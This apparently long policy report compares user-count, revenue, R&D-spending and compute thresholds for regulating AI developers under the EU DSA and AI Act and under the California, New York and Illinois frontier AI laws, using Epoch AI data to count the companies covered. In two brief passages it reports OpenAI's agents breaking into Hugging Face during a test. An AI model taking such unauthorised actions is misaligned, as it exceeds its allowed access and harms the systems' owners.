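The EU already regulates online platforms and search engines by user numbers under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million such users. That is roughly one in ten EU residents, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

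A service that passes 45 million users enters the strictest tier only once the Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine". The service then has four months to comply. The Commission can revoke the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a whole year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

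On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's list contained 28 designated services: 25 platforms and three search engines. The search engines were Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and ChatGPT, which on 31 August 2026 became the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

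OpenAI publishes user figures only for ChatGPT's search function. In the table below, the first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the fourth from the Commission's list, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

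| Date of the figure | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| Published in October 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web, so these figures leave out some of its users. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. It is less clear how far the new duties extend to ordinary conversations. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for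 OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a related system.

Compared with Article 55 of the AI Act, these duties better fit the theory that harm comes from reach. OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and users' mental well-being, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Outsiders could then look for a political slant themselves. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaches of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

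Other chatbots come under the DSA as part of a larger service. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has no designation of its own, but it is available on the social network X, which has one. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if a social network had incorporated it, as X did with Grok.

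In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that these requests produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had listed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that they should have. The European Commission has been investigating since January 2026. The harm spread because a very large social network had offered the tool to its users.

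The DSA can't replace a count of each model's users, because it applies to services. If 20 apps rely on the same model and each has three million users of its own, a bias in the model would affect 60 million people, but no app would come near the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

### Whether reach and compute cover the same companies

Among the signatories of the Code of Practice, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each have at least one service on the European Commission's DSA list, while Anthropic and Mistral AI have none. The list is a poor measure of how widely their models are used, since Amazon is on it for its online shop, and it also includes Zalando, Booking.com and Wikipedia. A fair comparison would need the number of EU users of each model, which companies don't publish.

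If the study is right that a few models have most of the users, a threshold in the millions would also concentrate the heaviest duties. But the most popular models may not be the largest. A 20-billion-parameter model needs a twentieth of the computation of a 400-billion-parameter one to write an answer of the same length, so a company that offers a free app to 20 million people has a strong reason to use the smaller model. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold.

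If the company also trained the 400-billion-parameter model on as much text, it already has duties under Article 55 for that model, and a reach threshold would only add a second model. If the 20-billion-parameter model is the largest it has ever trained, the threshold would bring a new company into the strictest tier. At the $2 chip-hour price used earlier, that company may have spent only about $2 million on the training run. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach threshold could burden more companies and draw attention away from frontier capabilities.

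A developer that publishes its model's weights could enter the tier because other companies build popular apps on the model. If the apps attract 30 million users, the developer may not know about most of those users and has no practical way to limit their number.

A reach threshold in the millions would miss a powerful model with few users, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offered only to 300 vetted laboratories. The compute threshold would cover it. Limiting access does reduce the danger of misuse. If one person in ten million would try to make a biological weapon, 50 million users would include about five such people, while 300 vetted users would probably include none. But someone could still steal the weights, and a model can cause harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. A reach threshold could therefore supplement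 the compute threshold but not replace it.

A threshold based on user numbers also takes effect slowly. OpenAI published a user figure far above 45 million in October 2025, the Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, and the additional duties start in January 2027. Some of that delay may be because treating a chatbot as a search engine was new, so the next case could be faster. Even so, a model has no users until its developer releases it, which is too late to require testing before release.

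## Company revenue and research spending as the threshold

An entity-based threshold selects companies by a property of the company, such as its spending or revenue, instead of a property of any single model. A developer has a budget long before it has a model to release, so a law with this kind of threshold can apply while a model is still in training. California, New York and Illinois combine entity-based and model-based thresholds, applying their strictest duties only to a company that has trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

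### What changes when the law selects a company

Some dangers in AI development don't come from a particular model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the body meant to check their decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use examples like these to argue that the law should select large developers and address their risky activities as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published their paper.

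Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company's best model might be able to carry out complex tasks on its own but lack non-public knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has some. Testing each model separately might reveal little risk, and a law that covered only the stronger model would not apply to the one with the weapons knowledge.

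A threshold based on training compute can also miss capable small models from large companies. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold based on company revenue or research spending would cover o1-mini because OpenAI is a large developer.

Regulating companies instead of individual models would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a law that requires a report for each new model has to define which of these changes matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions between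 those regular reports.

A law that selects companies by size can still regulate only their largest models, and a law can also regulate a whole company because of one large model. Regulating companies rather than models differs from the AI Act more in some areas than in others. For example, Article 55 already requires a provider to protect its model and physical infrastructure, but that duty does not cover the theft of a training method.

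### A trigger of $1 billion in research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (R&D) in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on general models counts, so a bank could leave out what it spends on software that detects card fraud. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a training compute threshold.

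The two expect a revenue and research spending threshold to need less updating than a compute threshold. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without a technical background can follow a company's spending more easily than advances in training methods.

A fixed threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending will cover more companies as the industry grows. A developer that spends $130 million this year and doubles its budget every year will pass it in three years. But each company covered will have at least $1 billion a year to spend on AI. A fixed compute threshold holds up less well over time, because it covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets as computing prices fall.

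Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a comparison with finance, where American law regulates many banks and insurers according to features of the institution, such as its size. Drug regulation instead starts from the individual product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the danger arises. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

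They think AI is more like banking, because a developer has to keep monitoring a widely used system and defending it against new attacks. This is true of a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. The comparison is weaker for open models, which are more like the drug, because a developer can't correct or withdraw every copy once it has published the weights.

A spending threshold also brings accounting disputes, because the sample wording leaves open how to count equipment that lasts several years. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion worth of chips that will last five years. If the whole price counts in the year of purchase, the company is above the threshold. If the company spreads the cost evenly, the chips add only $400 million a year, and it may stay below.

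A capable developer with a small budget is a harder problem. If a company spends $150 million a year and distils a model that nearly matches the leading ones, the trigger leaves it out, however dangerous the model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law on large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer. They would keep the law anyway, because the most advanced models would still carry risks of their own, and would also have society invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against the misuse of AI.

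### From training cost to company revenue

American legislators arrived at a revenue test in stages. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 applied a test based on the cost of the individual model. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the legislature added the $100 million minimum training cost because critics feared that cheaper compute would bring ordinary models over the bill's compute threshold.

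In effect, this condition raises the compute threshold as prices fall. At $1 per chip-hour, the law applies only once a developer has used about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This excludes ordinary models, but it also exempts a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous one.

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the earlier text also counted certain distilled models as frontier models. The amended version dropped both provisions and adopted California's revenue test.

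California's test is in Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the narrower successor to SB 1047. The legislature raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The figure is therefore more a political compromise than an estimate of the revenue at which danger begins. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

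### How the three state laws combine compute and revenue

The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word: *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

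Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to include its grocery sales. A chain that only uses other companies' models has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger could apply sooner because it counts planned spending.

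A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has some duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report that gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

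A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks from models used only within the company. The developer normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months.

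California and New York explicitly regulate some activity before release, whereas lawyers in Europe still disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing. (Illinois will require the framework from 2028.) But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would not have been reportable on that ground.

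The state laws also cover less than Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. The framework in these laws applies only to a company's frontier models, so a large developer could leave out a small but capable model such as o1-mini. California's whistleblower protection is broader because it includes catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

In California and in the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking the rules on reports and frameworks. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no such penalty. In California, however, its safety staff can sue it for retaliation.

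The main differences between the states are in enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement filed by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

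The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states might count compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in another. The shared wording makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. All three definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but none mentions synthetic data, failed runs or the compute used to train a teacher model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also points out that New York exempts academic research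 at accredited universities in the state, but California does not.

Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training starts that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders can easily verify the revenue of a listed company with published accounts, but a private start-up's revenue is harder to verify. They also have trouble checking a developer's figure for training compute.

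The California legislature also recognised that its thresholds might one day leave out dangerous developers. Its findings in SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

### Companies that split themselves up

A size threshold gives companies a reason to restructure to stay below it. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, give an example from banking. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. An AI company could similarly try to split its revenue or research spending among subsidiaries.

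The state laws add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own when applying the $500 million threshold. An affiliate is any person or entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through intermediaries. This prevents a group from avoiding the threshold by separating its research from its sales. If a group with $3 billion in revenue puts its research into one subsidiary and its sales into another, the research subsidiary has no revenue of its own but still counts as having $3 billion.

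The rule depends on control, which the laws' definitions do not explain. If an investor with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of a developer but cannot direct it, the investor's revenue probably does not count. If the investor later takes control, the developer may become subject to the full set of duties even though its models have not changed.

The affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company used that much by itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should allow them to treat the two companies as one developer. California's act has no such definition, so the outcome there would be less certain.

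Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to deal with such schemes. Courts can already disregard the legal separation between companies when owners abuse it, and banking law has tests for common control. They also think evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier (they estimate five to ten in the United States). That is plausible for a group that suddenly divides its laboratory among several new subsidiaries, but less convincing for a legally independent start-up that relies on a larger partner for chips and money.

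### Federal law

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). A federal law could displace, or pre-empt, the state laws. Pre-emption was already being debated when New York enacted its law, as the title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) indicates.

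California's act expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The California, New York and Illinois acts also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, once the state has designated it. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois it can cover the whole act, but the federal rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

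### Five companies under four rules

The five companies in the table are invented. The table compares four rules:

- The EU compute presumption covers a company that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- The American state test requires more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue.
- The R&D trigger is $1 billion a year, and the table assumes that all the AI research it lists is on general models.
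- The user threshold is hypothetical and covers any company whose AI products have more than ten million users.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue | AI R&D | Users | Rules that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an established AI developer | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | $10 billion | 200 million | All four |
| B, a research start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $300 million | 1 million | EU compute presumption |
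| C, the developer of a strong distilled model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $200 million | $150 million | 2 million | None |
| D, an app company that has adapted an open model | Light fine-tuning only | $100 million | $50 million | 50 million | User threshold |
| E, an industrial group with a model for its staff | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $100 billion | $5 billion | 300,000 | R&D trigger |

Only A falls under every rule. It could face a penalty of up to $600 million for breaching Article 55, but at most $1 million per violation in California. If A also offers a small model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, neither the EU's compute presumption nor the framework required in California covers it. The R&D trigger would allow the law to cover that model along with the rest of A's work.

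B spends more than seven times its revenue on research, and investors can cover the difference for years. If its next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, B will become a frontier developer in all three states, but it will have only the lighter duties and won't face the civil penalties that apply to large developers. Its revenue would have to grow more than twelvefold before the full duties applied. A revenue test therefore favours a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, even if its models are as capable as a large company's.

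Company E has five times Company A's revenue, but its model is too small to meet the American test. E meets the R&D trigger only if it spends enough on general models. If $4.1 billion of its $5 billion in R&D spending goes to factory robots and fraud detection, the remaining $900 million is below the trigger.

D exceeds the user threshold because the hypothetical rule counts a company's users. Röttger and colleagues would instead place the heavier duties on the developer of the open model. D's light fine-tuning would not normally bring it under the EU compute presumption.

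C is outside all four rules, although its model may be nearly as capable as A's. New York's original law might have covered C. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run cost about $5.6 million, just above the law's $5 million minimum for a single model. The law would have applied only if C had also used a frontier model as the teacher and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power. In Europe, C's model would join the strictest tier only if the Commission designated it.

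A law that applied to any company that met at least one of the four tests would cover A, B, D and E, but still not C. Lowering the compute threshold below 5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in C, along with many developers of weaker models. A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

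## How the companies covered today are counted

These rules are harder to apply to real companies than to invented ones, because most developers keep their training compute secret. The most often repeated figure for the EU is 5 to 15 companies. It comes from the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming that "only about 5-15 providers" would have the systemic-risk duties.

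The chairs wrote the chapter for a small group of companies because the Act's definition of systemic risk is tied to the most advanced models, and few companies can be at that level at any one time. Their examples of such models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not count the companies, and their statement contains no list or calculation.

The chairs also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models. If 30 companies turned out to have models above 10^25 FLOP, more companies would have the duties than the chairs assumed, though the chairs could still be right about which companies should have them. They did not expect every company in the group to be very large, and the chapter allows simplified ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups.

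### Steps in a count

The Act attaches its strictest duties to models, so a count has to start with models and end with companies. Each step can distort the result:

1. List the candidate models. Outsiders know only about models that someone has disclosed, which makes the count too low.
2. Estimate the training compute of each model whose developer has not published it. The errors can go either way.
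3. Remove the models that do not exceed 10^25 FLOP. Smaller models are more common than larger ones, so random errors probably lift more models over the line than they push below it. Leaving out every doubtful model has the opposite effect.
4. Remove models that no one offers in the EU and models that are not general-purpose. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market. A count that skips this step is too high.
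5. Set aside models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, since their transition period runs until August 2027. Including them makes the number of companies with duties today too high.
6. Group the models by provider, and check which providers belong to the same corporate group. Counting models as if each had its own company makes the total far too high, but treating a whole group as one provider can make it too low.
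7. Add models that the Commission has designated and companies that have modified someone else's model so heavily that they count as its provider. Remove any model whose provider has successfully contested the presumption. Outsiders may not hear about any of these cases.

Designation could become more important as companies build more agents, because the European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

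### Estimating compute from outside

The main public source for the early steps is a database run by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. The database, described in *AI Models*, has more than 3,500 entries. An automated search looks for new models every week, and Epoch generally adds major ones within two weeks of their release. Epoch aims to include most models that were state of the art, widely cited or historically significant, or that had a million monthly users. A large model that a company trains for its own staff and never announces can easily be missing.

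When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, according to its *Estimation*, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Providers can use the same method, but Epoch can use it only if the developer has disclosed both numbers.

Epoch can also estimate compute from the hardware used, as providers can. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, its 2020 model, took about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve between 30% and 50% utilisation, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, two-thirds higher. Missing technical details can matter more. In another case, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised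 circuits, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Some estimates of training compute start from what a developer has said about cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that cost, Epoch AI estimated that the training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

If a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models with known training compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores, then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

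Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, hiding the known values and then estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25. These estimates would have put both models above the European threshold, although their actual compute is below it.

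The method also becomes less reliable as training techniques improve. Newer models get higher scores from the same amount of compute, so a curve based on older models overestimates their training compute. Epoch did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also avoids using the method for "reasoning" models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

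Epoch divides the entries in its database into three groups by uncertainty. The 90% intervals extend to a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest interval, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. An estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with that interval could mean anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. (In its list of models above the threshold, Epoch puts GPT-4 in a more precise category.)

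Even if perfectly accurate, Epoch's main figure would not be the legal total, because it covers only pretraining, including that of any base model. Epoch records fine-tuning separately, while the Commission adds the two together. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning is therefore below the threshold in Epoch's main figure but above it under the Commission's guidelines.

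### A count from Epoch's list

Epoch has published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the latest from mid-2025. Grouping them by developer gives 12 companies. The table also shows which of these companies appear on the European Commission's list of signatories.

| Developer | Models on the list | Highest compute estimate | Signed the Safety and Security chapter |
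|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
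| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | No |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. Counting each model as a separate company would overstate the number of companies almost threefold. Epoch already does some grouping by not counting variants of the same model separately.

Inflection probably falls outside the Act's presumption, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP. The company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. It said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor. Without Inflection, the list has 31 models and 11 developers.

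Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch listed it. Removing it leaves 30 models, but Meta stays on the list because of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 generate video. They could meet the Commission's test for general-purpose models, which includes generating video from text. If they did not, 27 models would remain, still from 11 developers.

The list does not record where companies offer their models. If ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco had not placed the listed models on the EU market, seven developers would remain: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Nvidia. On these assumptions, Epoch's mid-2025 data give a range of 7 to 11 companies, which lies within the chairs' 5 to 15. The match is partly a coincidence, because the chairs meant the developers of the most advanced models, while Epoch's list includes older models that had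 long been surpassed, such as the original GPT-4.

The main uncertainty in the count comes from another 22 models that Epoch believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. If all 22 were above the threshold and each came from a different company not already counted, the total would rise from 11 to 33. The real maximum is lower because at least one of them, the video model Seedance, was developed by ByteDance, which is already counted. Still, if Epoch is wrong about a few of these models, the count could rise by several companies.

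Such errors are less likely to change the count for companies with many models above the threshold. OpenAI would drop off the list only if Epoch had been wrong about all eight of its models. Huawei's place is uncertain because it depends on a single model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and even Epoch's narrowest interval would run from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25. Mistral AI, the only developer on the list based in the EU, is also uncertain. Epoch estimated the compute of Mistral Large from its training cost and a cloud company's prices, then used that estimate to help work out the figure for Mistral Large 2. If both figures are slightly more than double the true values, no EU-based company remains on the list.

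Keeping only the precise estimates would make the count worse. Epoch labels nine of the 33 models "high-precision", and none of them comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These three companies have almost certainly crossed the threshold, but they publish too little for a precise estimate.

### Missing estimates for newer models

Almost every model on the list dates from before 2 August 2025, so the transition period limits what the list can show about duties that apply today. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that experts consider a model's release date important, because a company's name alone does not show which duties apply to a particular model. A company on the list has enforceable systemic-risk duties now only if it has since placed another model with systemic risk on the market. That is very likely for the leading developers, which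 release models often, but less certain for Aramco.

Counting these newer models requires compute estimates that the public often lacks. In a research summary updated in or after September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the same summary, it estimated that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, but another likely explanation is that developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the compute used.

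Epoch also estimates how much computing capacity companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents data on how five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) use their chips for research, training and inference. Such data can show that a company had the means to cross a threshold. The largest data centre Epoch knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At 50% utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in about eight hours.

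This doesn't prove that a company used the capacity to train one large model. That hardly matters for the five leading developers, because all five already have models above the threshold on Epoch's list. The difficult cases are smaller companies that rent chips for a few months and say little about what they trained. Some of the tens of models that Bertuzzi expected to cross the threshold during 2026 will belong to companies that were already above it. But unless many older developers have left the market, the strictest tier probably includes more companies now than in mid-2025.

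### Reports of 12 models and of more than 30

In spring 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that publishes briefs on AI regulation, credited Epoch with two very different counts of models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed its figure to an "April 2026 Frontier Compute Report" by Epoch, but told readers to check other figures from that report against the full document. *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) then reported more than 30 models, a rise of more than 18 in 12 days, but said it had no working link to its source and could not explain the increase. A later article on the site went back to 12.

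The figure of 12 can't be right for all models trained so far, because Epoch's list had 33 models, none later than mid-2025, and a model's training compute does not shrink after training. The figure of more than 30 is consistent with that list but adds no new information, and it would not be evidence of a sudden rise in 2026. Neither article is a sound basis for counting models, let alone companies.

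*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed compute thresholds by 2028, not how many companies will have duties.

### Signatories of the Code

The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code of Practice, and xAI, which has signed only the safety chapter. Besides the large developers, the 21 include Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, IBM, LINAGORA, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Only four of the 21 (Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI) have a model on Epoch's list. With xAI, five of the 12 developers on that list have signed at least the safety chapter.

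Counting the 22 signatories would therefore produce errors in both directions. A company can sign the Code without having a model that poses systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter doesn't apply to it. Meta, by contrast, has models above the threshold but has not signed. Amazon and Microsoft are harder to classify because both have signed but neither has a model on Epoch's list. They may still have models above the threshold, since the list is old and the Commission may know more than Epoch.

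### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, but this number is not a count of companies in the strictest tier either. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the requests fell into two sets. One concerned safety, security, external testing and monitoring after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

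The copyright requests concern the basic duties of all providers and went only to companies with apparent gaps in compliance. They might therefore have gone to a small developer that had not published its summaries, but would not have gone to a large one that had.

Accounts differ on which companies the figure of more than 30 covers. Mondaq gives it as the number in the copyright set alone. In TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier describes more than 30 companies across two main areas, and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports the same. Arab 48 wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, which would put all of them in the safety set. Regnier's statement is the best evidence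 of the three, so the figure probably covers both sets. In that case, the safety set is smaller, but nobody outside the Commission can tell by how much.

The recipients of the safety requests are only partly known. According to Mondaq, Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, but both appeared in a later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Arab 48 reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies. The Commission evidently considers that at least some Chinese developers offer general-purpose models in the Union, which is a reason not to exclude all of them from a count.

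### An official count

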